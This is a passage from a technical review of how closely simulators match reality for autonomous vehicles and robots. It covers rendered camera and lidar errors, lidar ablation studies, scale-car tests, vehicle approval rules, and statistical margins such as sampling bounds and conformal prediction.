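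A reconstructed scene can match the photographs and still have the wrong shape. Suppose a parked car is 10 m ahead, and the network has placed a slightly larger copy of it 11 m ahead. The two look the same from the recorded position. If the camera moves 1 m sideways, the rendered car appears about 10 pixels from where it should be in an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees. Moving the camera 2 m doubles the error. Driving straight ahead provides little evidence to correct such mistakes, because objects in front of the camera barely shift sideways from one image to the next. The network has no data on surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the hidden side of a lorry.

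*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) measured how such errors affect perception software. The study used NeuRAD, then the best method of this kind for rendering driving scenes, and nuScenes, a public dataset of drives. The researchers withheld some images from NeuRAD's training, rendered the same views, and ran four neural networks on both the real and the rendered images. Three detect vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and the fourth, MapTRv2, maps lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries.

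| Network | Score on real images | Score on rendered images | Drop | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 72 |

The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the network misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. Detection agreement uses the same scale and measures how closely the network's output on rendered images matches its output on real ones, including any mistakes.

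PETR and BEVFormer are almost equally accurate on real images, but BEVFormer is 9 points ahead on rendered ones. A company choosing between them in this simulator would see a large difference that is absent on real images. The sim-to-real gap depends on the detector as well as the renderer, so no single accuracy figure for a renderer applies to every car.

These views all lay between recorded ones. Lindström and colleagues then moved the virtual car sideways in a smaller set of scenes, using detectors they had retrained on images with NeRF-like flaws. BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77 on the recorded path to 68 at 1 m away and 60 at 2 m. A full lane change is more than 3 m. Rendering errors explain only part of the decline, because some objects would also have been hidden from a real camera 2 m to the left. There are no real images from that position for comparison.

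In one example, a shift of 2 m put the virtual car across the left edge of the road, but the MapTRv2 network drew the edge to the left of the car, where it is in nearly all ordinary driving. A check that relied on this map would have cleared a manoeuvre that left the road. Turning the virtual car by 30 degrees lowered the network's score from 56 to 19. Adding rotated views to its training raised the score to 43. Much of the loss therefore came from the rarity of such views in the training data.

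Retraining the detectors on rendered or NeRF-like images brought their results on real and rendered images closer together, but it also changed the software under test. PETR's score on real images fell from 38.6 to 35.1 after training with rendered images, and to 31.4 after training with NeRF-like images. A simulation that matches reality for the retrained detector is useful only if the company also uses that detector in its cars.

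Lindström and colleagues found that an image-quality score called FID tracked detection agreement well, so it could warn engineers when the virtual camera has moved too far. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so it does not need a real photograph from the new position. It worsened from 52 on the recorded path to 96 at 2 m. The team tested only one renderer and one detector, and the relationship may not hold for others. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models and found that the one with better visual scores followed commands less often.

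The results cover only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no method at the time could render lens flare or spray from wet roads. NeuRAD also modeled every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

### Three measures of the same mismatch

Lindström and colleagues compared what perception software reported, but they did not test what a car would have done with the reports. If y is the sensor data, P the perception software and π the planner, engineers can measure the mismatch at three points:

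$$d_{data} = \|y_{sim} - y_{real}\|$$

$$d_{perc} = D\left(P(y_{sim}),\, P(y_{real})\right)$$

$$d_{plan} = D\left(\pi(P(y_{sim})),\, \pi(P(y_{real}))\right)$$

The first is the difference in raw data, the second the difference in perception output, and the third the difference in the driving decision. D is any suitable distance measure.

A small difference in lidar data can greatly change a car's decision. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary motorcycle, and its detector reports an object only if it receives at least ten lidar points from it. At 60 m, ten pulses return from the simulated motorcycle, but only six return from the real one because its paint is dark. The detector therefore misses the real motorcycle. If each scan has 100,000 points and the rest are identical, the two scans differ by only 0.004 per cent.

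The number of points on an object grows roughly with the inverse square of its distance, so the real detector first reports the motorcycle at about 46 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. It stops with 10 m to spare in simulation, but in reality it hits the motorcycle at about 21 km/h.

Large errors in simulated sensor data can also leave the outcome unchanged. A simulator could misplace every leaf in a roadside hedge, changing thousands of lidar points, without affecting the car's path. An average error over the raw data gives errors in the hedge the same weight as errors in a motorcycle.

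*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies published since 2018 and recorded what each one measured. Sensor data or perception appeared in 107 studies and the car's behaviour in 96, while 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 8 reported whether tests passed or failed, or how often the driving system disengaged, which are the closest of these measures to a check's verdict. Sixty-one studies combined measures from more than one stage, but that alone does not show that an error in the sensor data changed the outcome. Showing this requires changing one part of the simulated data and running the rest of the system again.

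### Lidar errors that reach the driving plan

Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, did this for lidar. A lidar sends out a laser pulse and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. Whether it registers a reflection at all depends on the power that comes back:

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,D_r^2\,\eta_{atm}\,\eta_{sys}\,\sigma}{4\pi R^4 \beta_t^2}$$

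P_t is the transmitted power, D_r the diameter of the receiver, R the distance and β_t the width of the beam. The two η terms account for losses in the air and in the device, and σ describes how large and reflective the target is. For a target with a fixed σ, doubling the distance cuts the returning power to a sixteenth. If that power falls too low, the lidar records no point.

Many simulators simplify this process. They trace one ray per pulse, and the first surface in its path always returns exactly one point. The team built a simulator of this kind and tested it on *paired scenes*:

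1. They recorded twenty clips of 20 seconds each on a Californian highway, using a car with three lidars.
2. They rebuilt each clip as a digital twin, with every vehicle in its recorded position.
3. They simulated the lidar data for the same moments.
4. They ran the same driving software on the real and simulated data and compared its detections, its forecasts of other vehicles' movements and its planned path.

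To find out which errors mattered, the researchers then used the real lidar data to correct one kind of error at a time. The results therefore show what a perfect model of each effect could achieve, and a working simulator might not do as well.

| Correction to the simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Distance between plans after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Remove points that the real lidar missed | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
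| Add multiple echoes of one pulse | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Add other real points missing from the simulation | 0.81 | 3.21 m |
| Correct the distances of matching points | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Correct distances and remove missed points | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

(The agreement scores treat the detections on real data as correct and have a maximum of 1. The paper's diagram defines the plan difference as a distance in metres, although its printed formula adds up squared distances.)

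Correcting distances helped more than any other single change. It removes random noise, repairs badly modelled vehicle shapes, and accounts for pulses that pass through a window and return from inside a car. Removing missed points made the plans slightly worse on its own, but it halved the remaining difference once the distances were corrected. An engineer who tested each change separately would have rejected removing missed points, even though the best combination includes both changes.

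Multiple echoes occur when part of a pulse bounces off one surface and part off another. They made up only about 5 per cent of the points, but adding them brought the plans 16 per cent closer together. Accounting for the other missing points, from causes such as exhaust fumes and very reflective surfaces, improved detection more but left the plans almost unchanged. A team that judged its simulator by detection alone would therefore have worked on these points before the echoes. They helped mainly with distant objects, which may be less likely to affect the next five seconds of driving.

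Simulating other vehicles' movement during a scan mattered about as much as getting distances right. A lidar of this type takes about a tenth of a second to rotate once, and in that time a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 3 m. Many simulators freeze the traffic during each scan, so they can place vehicles metres from where the real lidar would record them. When Manivasagam and colleagues let the other vehicles move, detection agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.77 and the distance between plans fell from 4.57 to 3.15 m. Simulating the lidar's own movement had little effect, probably because the driving software already corrects for the car's motion. Using the lidar's exact laser angles instead of evenly spaced ones reduced the distance between plans by only 0.13 m.

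Changing the 3D vehicle models also moved the perception and planning results in opposite directions. Replacing the vehicles reconstructed from lidar recordings with a mixture of artists' models and cleaned-up reconstructions lowered detection agreement from 0.77 to 0.72 but reduced the difference between plans from 3.22 to 3.06 m. The team suspects that the mixture represented the vehicles directly in front of and behind the car more accurately.

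Overall accuracy was an even weaker guide. Removing the missed points narrowed the difference between the detector's average precision on simulated and real data from 0.047 to 0.035, but the individual detections agreed less than before. This is possible because two sets of detections can contain the same number of errors and still disagree about which vehicles are there.

The clips total less than seven minutes of driving on one highway, and most of the team worked for Waabi, a self-driving company that develops its own simulator. The published average difference between plans also does not show how many verdicts would change, because it does not separate differences along the lane from sideways ones. Three metres along the lane is about 2 per cent of the distance a car covers in five seconds at 30 m/s, but three metres sideways could put it in the next lane.

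The test was also *open-loop*, meaning the software made a new plan at each moment but the car always followed the recorded path. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out its plan, which changes the next sensor readings. A small steering error may then shrink or grow.

### The same laps in simulation and on a track

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran closed-loop tests with a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model car, on an 11 m indoor track. They rebuilt the track in a simulator and matched the camera's position, field of view and frame rate. Three neural network designs steered the car from camera images. To provoke failures, they used software to alter the images during each lap by adding blur, noise or artificial fog, or by changing the brightness.

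In ordinary laps, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track differed. The real car followed a more jagged path, which Stocco and colleagues attribute to noisier images and to the delay before the steering responds. Of their measures, steering was the closest to the driving decision, yet its similar distribution did not guarantee that the car would move the same way.

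With the altered images, the car left the track about as often in simulation as in reality, but often under different conditions. It did so in 197 of 285 simulated laps (69 per cent) and 206 of 285 real ones (72 per cent). Of 86 successful simulated laps that the team followed up, 25 failed on the real track. If the simulator had served as a check, 29 per cent of the laps it cleared would therefore have failed. (The paper's tables differ slightly on how many simulated laps succeeded.)

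Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation produced the largest difference, with 18 of 45 laps succeeding in simulation and only 7 on the track. With reduced image resolution, the real car did slightly better, with 35 successes to 30 in simulation. With *adversarial* changes, which are patterns that software calculates to mislead the network, 4 of 36 laps succeeded in simulation and 14 on the track. The team thinks that noise in real images weakens these patterns. A single safety margin could not correct this simulator, because it overestimated success under some conditions and underestimated it under others.

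Part of the disagreement may have other causes. Each condition had only one lap in each setting, so chance variation between laps counts as a difference between simulation and reality. The team also trained separate networks of the same design for the two settings, each on images from its own setting. A command check would normally require the same trained software in both.

The simulated laps helped identify which successes might not carry over to the real track. The team ran each network repeatedly with random parts switched off and used the spread of its answers as a measure of uncertainty. Repeating only the 42 successful laps with high uncertainty on the real track would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the 4 missed failures as 5 per cent, their share of all 86 laps, but they are 16 per cent of the failures.

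### Generated sensor data and the missing radar evidence

All three experiments used software that is now several years old, and rendering methods have since changed. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model (Waymo, 2026). In one example, the simulation begins with a recorded encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way, then switches to generated camera and lidar data as the Waymo car takes evasive action. The method is meant to address the problem that limits reconstruction by generating views that the recording did not capture.

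The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Genie 3 learned from a large, varied set of videos and was then trained further to turn that knowledge into lidar data suited to Waymo's sensors. The broader training could help simulate events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. But Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how closely its driving software's detections or decisions in simulation match those on real data.

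Errors in generated views may also be harder to notice than errors in reconstructed ones. A NeRF often produces a blur where it lacks data, which an engineer can notice and an image-quality score can detect. A generative model can fill the same area with a sharp, empty lane, even if a cyclist was there. Waymo could measure part of this risk by generating sensor data for drives it has already recorded and comparing the plans produced from the generated and recorded data. To check a path the car did not take, Waymo would still need to drive a second car along it or stage the scene on a track.

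There is much less evidence for radar. A radar measures distance with radio waves and speed from the change in their frequency. The waves bounce off guard rails, road surfaces and other vehicles, which can create false objects, much as repeated reflections do in lidar. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 10 studies of radar perception alone, compared with 56 for cameras and 23 for lidar. One of the 10, by Wachtel and colleagues, tested a radar model under non-ideal conditions. Only five studies in the survey tried to reduce the gap by modelling the physics of radar alone. These counts do not measure which radar errors change a driving decision, so radar has no established ranking of effects like the one for lidar.

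### Simulation as evidence for vehicle approval

Regulators also have to judge how well simulated tests represent reality when a manufacturer submits them as evidence that its cars are safe. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedure for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III provides a framework for assessing the credibility of the *virtual toolchain* (the models and programs behind the simulated tests) and specifies the documents the manufacturer has to provide.

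The framework includes software checks and comparisons with the real world. Manufacturers must show that their models represent real conditions accurately, according to *Digital Twin Qualification*, a page from Validas, which qualifies such tools. The page lists code verification, which tests whether a program solves its equations as intended, and calculation verification, which estimates numerical errors such as those from dividing time into steps, among the required steps. Siemens, which sells simulation software, adds that the assessment covers how well the results transfer to real-world performance and how the manufacturer manages its models.

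The checks on the software could not catch the error in the motorcycle example, because the lidar program might solve its equations perfectly and still use the wrong reflectivity for dark paint. Only validation, the comparison with real measurements, could reveal the mistake, and only with a suitable measure. The collision would show up in a comparison of stopping positions, but whole scans would differ by just 0.004 per cent.

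The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation on 3 March 2026. One change requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations involved in developing or operating the driving system, so that the safety management rules are met throughout.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, adopted a regulation for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. A manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, and must operate a safety management system. UN News (2026) reports that the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support their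 claims with track tests and real-world trials as well as simulation.

The regulation did not come into force immediately after the forum's vote; UN News reported in June that it was expected to do so in about a month. According to a United Nations notice (2026) that still labels the text a draft, an adopted regulation takes effect on the date it specifies, but only in countries that have not objected or opted out.

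The EU and UN rules assess a type of vehicle and the manufacturer's evidence for it, not single commands at run time. An authority may accept a toolchain because its results match a set of physical tests, but it may still be wrong about a particular overtaking manoeuvre on a wet evening.

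## Bounding the gap on small wheeled robots and a walking robot

An authority that accepts a simulator because it matched a set of physical tests still has no figure for how wrong the next prediction could be. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured how far a robot strays from its simulator, added that much uncertainty to the simulator, and accepted a controller only if it stayed safe with that uncertainty included. The method approves a whole controller before use rather than each command, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

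The team used the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech that researchers can operate remotely, and a four-legged walking robot. Both had the same simple simulator, a *unicycle model*, in which a machine moves in the direction it faces and can turn. The model has no wheels, legs or friction, so their effects are all part of the gap. The procedure had six steps:

1. Drive the robot to a random position and record its state.
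2. Choose a random forward speed and turning rate, and give them to both the robot and the model.
3. After one model step, measure the distance between the robot's actual state and the predicted one.
4. Repeat, and take the largest distance as the gap.
5. Add a random disturbance of up to that size to every step of the simulation.
6. Run the controller on randomly generated obstacle courses in this simulator, and record its lowest safety score.

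A crash scored −1. A run without a crash in 200 steps scored zero or more, depending on how far the robot advanced towards a goal.

### The worst of N samples

Taking the largest error seen so far may look careless, because the next one could be larger. But it is possible to calculate how often that will happen. Let t be an error size that a fraction ε of all cases reach or exceed. The largest of N samples is below t only if every sample is. Each sample is below t with probability 1 − ε, so if the samples are independent, all of them are below t with probability (1 − ε)^N. Otherwise the largest sample is at least t, and no more than a fraction ε of future cases can exceed it. The worst of N samples therefore bounds all but a fraction ε of cases with confidence

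$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

To cover 99 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence, N must satisfy 0.99^N ≤ 0.05:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The bound requires 299 samples, the same number of clean trials that the humanoid's stop monitor would have needed. It holds for any distribution of errors, but the samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the future cases.

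Akella and colleagues applied the bound separately to the gap and to the simulated safety scores. For the latter, they used the lowest score instead of the largest error.

| | Robotarium | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Paired samples used to measure the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of single steps covered, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Length of one model step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Obstacles | 10 fixed, 3 moving robots | 5 fixed |
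| Simulated runs used for the lowest score | 300 | 300 |
| Share of simulated runs covered, with 95% confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Successful hardware runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |

(The paper also gives 500 as the number of simulated scenarios per verification.)

The robots reached their goals without a collision in all 50 hardware runs, and the team had not tuned the controllers on the hardware. These runs alone are compatible with failure rates of up to 7 per cent on the Robotarium and 26 per cent on the walking robot, by the calculation used for the drone flights. The 99 per cent claim therefore depends mostly on the measured gap and the simulation.

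The team also tested the bounds. It collected 2,400 samples in total on the Robotarium, and the gap calculated from the first 600 was larger than 99.5 per cent of them. It then simulated 20,000 scenarios for each final controller, and the lowest score from the original 300 also remained a valid bound.

The larger simulation mattered because the team had tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before finding one that passed. If ten controllers each fail slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. The confidence level for a single test therefore does not apply to a controller chosen from several because it passed.

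Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address this problem for systems whose controllers change repeatedly. They fix a total risk α of ever approving an unsafe controller and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, test number k, counting from zero, receives

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

These shares never add up to more than α, however many tests follow. With a total of 5 per cent, the first test may use 2.5 per cent and the tenth only 0.045 per cent. If the engineers apply this rule to the sampling bound above, the first controller needs 368 runs without a failure and the tenth needs 766. Even a long search is practical in simulation, but the extra runs would be expensive on hardware.

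### From one step to a whole run

The measured gap covers 99.5 per cent of single steps on the Robotarium, and a simulated run has up to 200 steps. If coverage is exactly 99.5 per cent and steps are independent, a real robot stays within the gap at every step in only 37 per cent of runs:

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

If steps were independent, the walking robot's 97 per cent per step would give a 0.2 per cent chance of staying within the gap for all 200 steps. Steps in the same run are not independent, so adding the chances of exceeding the gap at each step gives only an upper limit on the chance of exceeding it at least once. For the Robotarium, that limit is 200 × 0.5 = 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Exceeding the gap for one step need not cause a crash, since the controller can correct the error at the next step, but the published figures do not limit how often a crash will follow.

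If the chances of a violation at each step are added up, guaranteeing that 99 per cent of 200-step runs stay within the gap would require a violation rate of at most 0.005 per cent per step. The sampling bound would then require about 60,000 single-step samples. Treating a whole run as one sample and recording its largest error requires only 299 paired runs, but each is a complete run of the task on the real machine.

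The simulator draws a new random disturbance at each step, so the disturbances partly cancel out, whereas a steady disturbance adds up. Suppose each step shifts a robot sideways by a random amount of up to 1 cm in either direction and the controller doesn't correct it. After 200 steps the robot is typically about 8 cm off course. A worn wheel that pulls the robot 1 cm to the left at every step would put it 2 m off course, although no single step exceeds the limit. Feedback from the controller reduces both errors, but the random simulation seldom tests the controller against a steady pull.

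In another respect, the simulation is too strict. The gap of 0.198 on the Robotarium combines position in metres and heading in radians. At the published speed limits, the model robot can move only 0.7 cm and turn only about 6 degrees in one step, which lasts a thirtieth of a second. A real robot of similar speed can't be 20 cm from its predicted position after one step, so most of the gap is probably heading error or noise in the tracking system. But the paper defines the disturbance in a way that lets it shift the simulated robot's position by almost 20 cm at each step. Separate limits for position and heading would avoid this.

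Moving from the simulation to a claim about the real robot requires adding the errors of both estimates. Suppose the simulated score exceeds the real one by more than a margin Δ in at most 1 per cent of runs, and falls below Δ in at most 1 per cent of runs. The real robot is then safe in at least 98 per cent of runs. If each statement holds with 95 per cent confidence, both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.

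### A simulated pass and a real failure

The same team applied such a margin to whole manoeuvres in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022). A Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, was commanded to walk at speeds between 0.2 m/s backwards and 0.3 m/s forwards. Its speed had to overshoot the command by no more than a set amount in the first half-second, then stay close to the command for the next second. The score measured how far the robot was from breaking either rule, and was negative if it broke one.

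The researchers did not choose the speeds at random. They used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model of the results so far selects the next test, to search for the speed with the lowest simulated score and the speed with the largest difference between simulated and real scores. Subtracting the difference from the simulated score gives a lower limit for the real one:

$$\rho_{real} \ge \rho_{sim} - e$$

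In the laboratory, the lowest simulated score was 0.014, so the simulation alone would have cleared the robot at every speed. Subtracting the largest difference, 0.105, as a margin gives a lower limit of −0.091, and a check that used this limit would have blocked the robot. The worst hardware run failed with a score of −0.045, so the margin would have prevented a false clearance, although the limit was lower than the robot's actual worst score.

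Akella and colleagues attribute this failure to the battery. As it ran down, the motors could no longer reach the highest forward speed. The gap thus changed even as the team measured it in a laboratory, and a margin based on tests with a full battery would have been too small later in the day.

The gap also depended on the ground. It was smallest in the laboratory and largest, at 0.127, on a stone ramp of about 4 degrees, where the robot struggled to walk backwards. A command with a simulated score of 0.11 would pass a check that used the laboratory's margin but fail one that used the ramp's. The gap was almost the same on slightly muddy grass as on lightly sanded ground. All the outdoor failures involved slipping, and two were catastrophic.

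### A margin from 99 paired runs

*Conformal prediction* sets its margin without assuming that past errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle. Engineers run 99 commands both in the simulator and on the robot. For each command, they subtract the smallest real distance to an obstacle from the smallest simulated one, so a positive error means the robot came closer to an obstacle than it did in simulation. Then they sort the errors.

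If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones. It lands above the 95th smallest in only 5 of these places. The 95th smallest error therefore covers a new run with a probability of 95 per cent. In general, with K runs and an allowed failure rate δ, the margin is the error with rank

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

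where the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is 6 cm, the stricter clearance rule is

$$d_{sim} \ge 10\ \text{cm} + 6\ \text{cm} = 16\ \text{cm}$$

The original rule would have cleared a command with a simulated distance of 14 cm, but the new rule blocks it. Many such commands would have been safe, so the margin also causes more false blocks.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected. About one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 91 per cent of future runs. The sampling bound gives a stronger guarantee for the set they did collect. With 95 per cent confidence, the largest of the 99 errors covers at least 97 per cent of runs, but it may be much bigger than the 95th.

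The guarantee also applies only to the proposed commands as a whole, not to the cleared ones separately. Out of 1,000 proposed commands, about 50 may have errors above the margin. If the check clears only 100, all 50 could be among them, making half of the cleared commands unsafe. A planner that searches for high simulated scores makes this more likely.

The prediction can be wrong at many moments in a run. An older method calculates a separate margin for each moment and divides the allowed failure rate among them. With 200 moments and a total of 5 per cent, each moment gets 0.025 per cent, and a finite margin requires at least 3,999 runs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the largest error in each run, after scaling the errors so that harder-to-predict moments do not dominate. One ranking of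 these largest errors then covers the whole run, and 19 runs are enough for a finite margin.

### Margins that depend on state and command

A single margin has to be large enough for the hardest situation, so a robot that matches its simulator closely at walking pace but drifts in fast turns would need the fast-turn margin everywhere. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the single margin with a function γ(x, u), which gives a margin for each state x and command u.

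Their method compares two simulators. One is a short set of equations, f, in which the same command always has the same effect. The other, f̂, is a detailed physics simulator with random noise w. For each component i of the state, such as position or heading, γ must bound the difference between the equations and the detailed simulator's average result:

$$\left|E_w\left[\hat f_i(x,u,w)\right]-f_i(x,u)\right| \le \gamma_i(x,u)$$

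The team samples states densely enough that every possible state lies within a small distance ε of a sampled one. At each sample it tries every command, runs the detailed simulator 1,000 times and averages the results. An optimisation program then fits a function that lies above all the measured differences. The final margin adds an allowance for the states between the samples and another for the error in the averages:

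$$\gamma_i(x,u) = L_i\,\varepsilon + q_i^{\top}p_i(x,u) + \delta_i$$

The middle term is the fitted function. L limits how quickly the quantities can change from one state to the next, and δ is the allowance for the averages. The method assumes that such a limit exists, that the noise has bounded variance, and that the robot chooses from a finite list of commands. The researchers estimate L and the variance from data.

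In the main test, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Sangeerth and colleagues had designed one controller with an earlier version of the method, which ignored the noise. It collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but all the runs began from the same starting position.

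The function hardly varied in this test. The robot's forward speed changed its position margin by less than 1 per cent, and no other variable had a noticeable effect. The improvement therefore came from accounting for the noise, and the test does not show how much can be gained by making the margin depend on state and command.

The stated guarantee of 95.95 per cent is also doubtful. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its expected value when the variance is known. With the variances, allowances and number of repetitions printed in the paper, the inequality gives about 57 per cent, so at least one of the printed values must be wrong. The proof also establishes the probability only for a single state and command, but a run passes through many.

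Even a correct bound of this kind would apply only to the average next state. Suppose half of all runs in a corridor drift 30 cm left, half drift 30 cm right, and every robot hits a wall. The average path still runs safely down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues recognise this limit and plan to extend the method to individual paths.

They have not yet measured the gap on real hardware either, and their sampling scheme would be hard to use there. With the published spacing, covering the TurtleBot's states takes at least 4.9 million samples. Each sample needs 441 commands, each repeated 1,000 times, for a total of about two trillion simulated steps. The reported 8.7 hours of data collection seems far too short for that. On a real robot, engineers would have to sample far fewer states and rely much more on the assumption that the gap changes slowly between them.

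### Paying for a change in conditions

All these margins can fail when conditions change. The walking robot's laboratory margin was too small for the ramp, and Perseverance slipped badly on a ripple it had crossed four months earlier. Ranking past errors does not show how large the errors will be on a surface where the robot has not been tested.

*Robust conformal prediction*, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to checks on running machines, widens the margin to allow for a stated amount of change. One way to express the change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 2 per cent, an event that happens in 3 per cent of old runs can happen in at most 5 per cent of new ones. To keep the failure rate at 5 per cent after the change, the engineers therefore need a margin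 that fails in at most 3 per cent of runs under the old conditions. For a change of size s, the rank becomes

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+s) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin grows as follows:

| Allowed change | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95th smallest error |
| 2% | 97th smallest error |
| 4% | largest error |
| 5% or more | no finite margin |

The method fails at 5 per cent because that much change could mean that one run in twenty is unlike any that occurred before, with errors of any size. More data from the old conditions would not help.

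Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from an F-16 aircraft that had to stay above a minimum height. They calculated margins from 2,000 runs with random noise and applied them to runs with about a sixth more noise. The ordinary margin fell short of the 80 per cent coverage target, and the robust one reached it. A more cautious variant, which bounds each part of the safety rule separately, reached 80 per cent even without the robust correction, because its margins were already wider than necessary.

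The second test used a robot arm in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator. The arm had to carry a box past a human inspector at moderate speed. To create the change, the team moved the 20 cm wide square in which the box could start by 1 cm in each direction, which put about 10 per cent of the new starting positions outside the old square. This shift exceeds the change that a 5 per cent failure rate allows when the change is measured on the starting positions. Its effect on the prediction errors can be smaller, so the team measured the change on those errors instead.

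To do so, it compared errors from 800 simulated runs under each set of conditions. If engineers had 800 runs of a real robot under the new conditions, they could rank the new errors directly and would not need the correction. The method is most useful when few or no such runs exist, and then somebody has to estimate the amount of change by judgment. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to groups of drones and acknowledge that this amount is often not known in advance. They treat it as a setting that makes the check more or less cautious. Their experiments also ran in a simulator.

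An engineer can sometimes justify the bound on the total variation distance. If a warehouse robot will meet a wet floor in at most 2 per cent of its runs and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 2 per cent, however slippery the floor is. But if the robot moves permanently from the laboratory to a ramp, every run changes, and the distance can be close to 100 per cent.

Total variation counts how many runs differ, but not by how much. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that related measures can mislead in the same way. If one system always stays at position 0 and another always stays 1 mm away, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure, is infinite, although the difference would rarely matter. They prefer to give both systems the same input and measure the distance between their paths. If that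 distance stays below 5 cm in 95 per cent of runs, and the simulated path keeps 5 cm more than the required clearance, the real machine will keep the required clearance with at least 95 per cent probability. Their margin is in centimetres, so an engineer can compare it with the effect of a ramp or a worn wheel. But it also has to come from runs under the conditions in which the machine will work.

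Other methods avoid estimating the gap. Tangri and Calliess judge a new controller entirely on real data from an older, safe one already in use, giving more weight to recorded actions that the new controller would choose more often. A poor simulator produces candidate controllers that need more real data to pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee. The old controller must sometimes have taken the actions the new one would choose, so the method cannot assess a command that has never been tried. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) likewise uses simulators only to narrow an estimate that real trials support. Both guarantees concern average performance under the conditions in which the real data were collected, and neither applies if those conditions later change.

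### Sensor readings outside the bound

Akella and colleagues measured only the gap in motion in their Robotarium and walking-robot experiments. They could read the robots' true positions and headings, so their simulator needed no sensor model and their gap includes no camera or lidar errors. A robot that avoids obstacles with its own camera could stay within the measured gap at every step and still drive into a box that its software failed to detect. The simulation-gap functions have the same limitation because they compare one predicted state with another.

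Conformal prediction can cover more kinds of error, because it works with any error that engineers can measure after a run. If the real robot steers by its own camera in the 99 paired runs, its smallest distance to an obstacle reflects any perception mistakes, and so does the margin. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the same kind of calibration to a robot that handles a bottle. When a learned world model predicts that the next movements are likely to cause a spill, a backup controller takes over. The calibrated threshold limits how often the check accepts movements that lead to a spill, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. For images, the lighting, the background and the state of the lens must also be similar. Bounding the perception error itself requires a limit on how far the position estimated from an image can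 be wrong, which researchers have tried to establish for an aircraft that taxis by camera.

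## An aircraft taxiing by camera, verified on generated images

A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan photographs the runway ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) sets out to prove that this controller keeps the aircraft on the runway. Like the Robotarium method, the proof approves a controller before use rather than checking individual commands.

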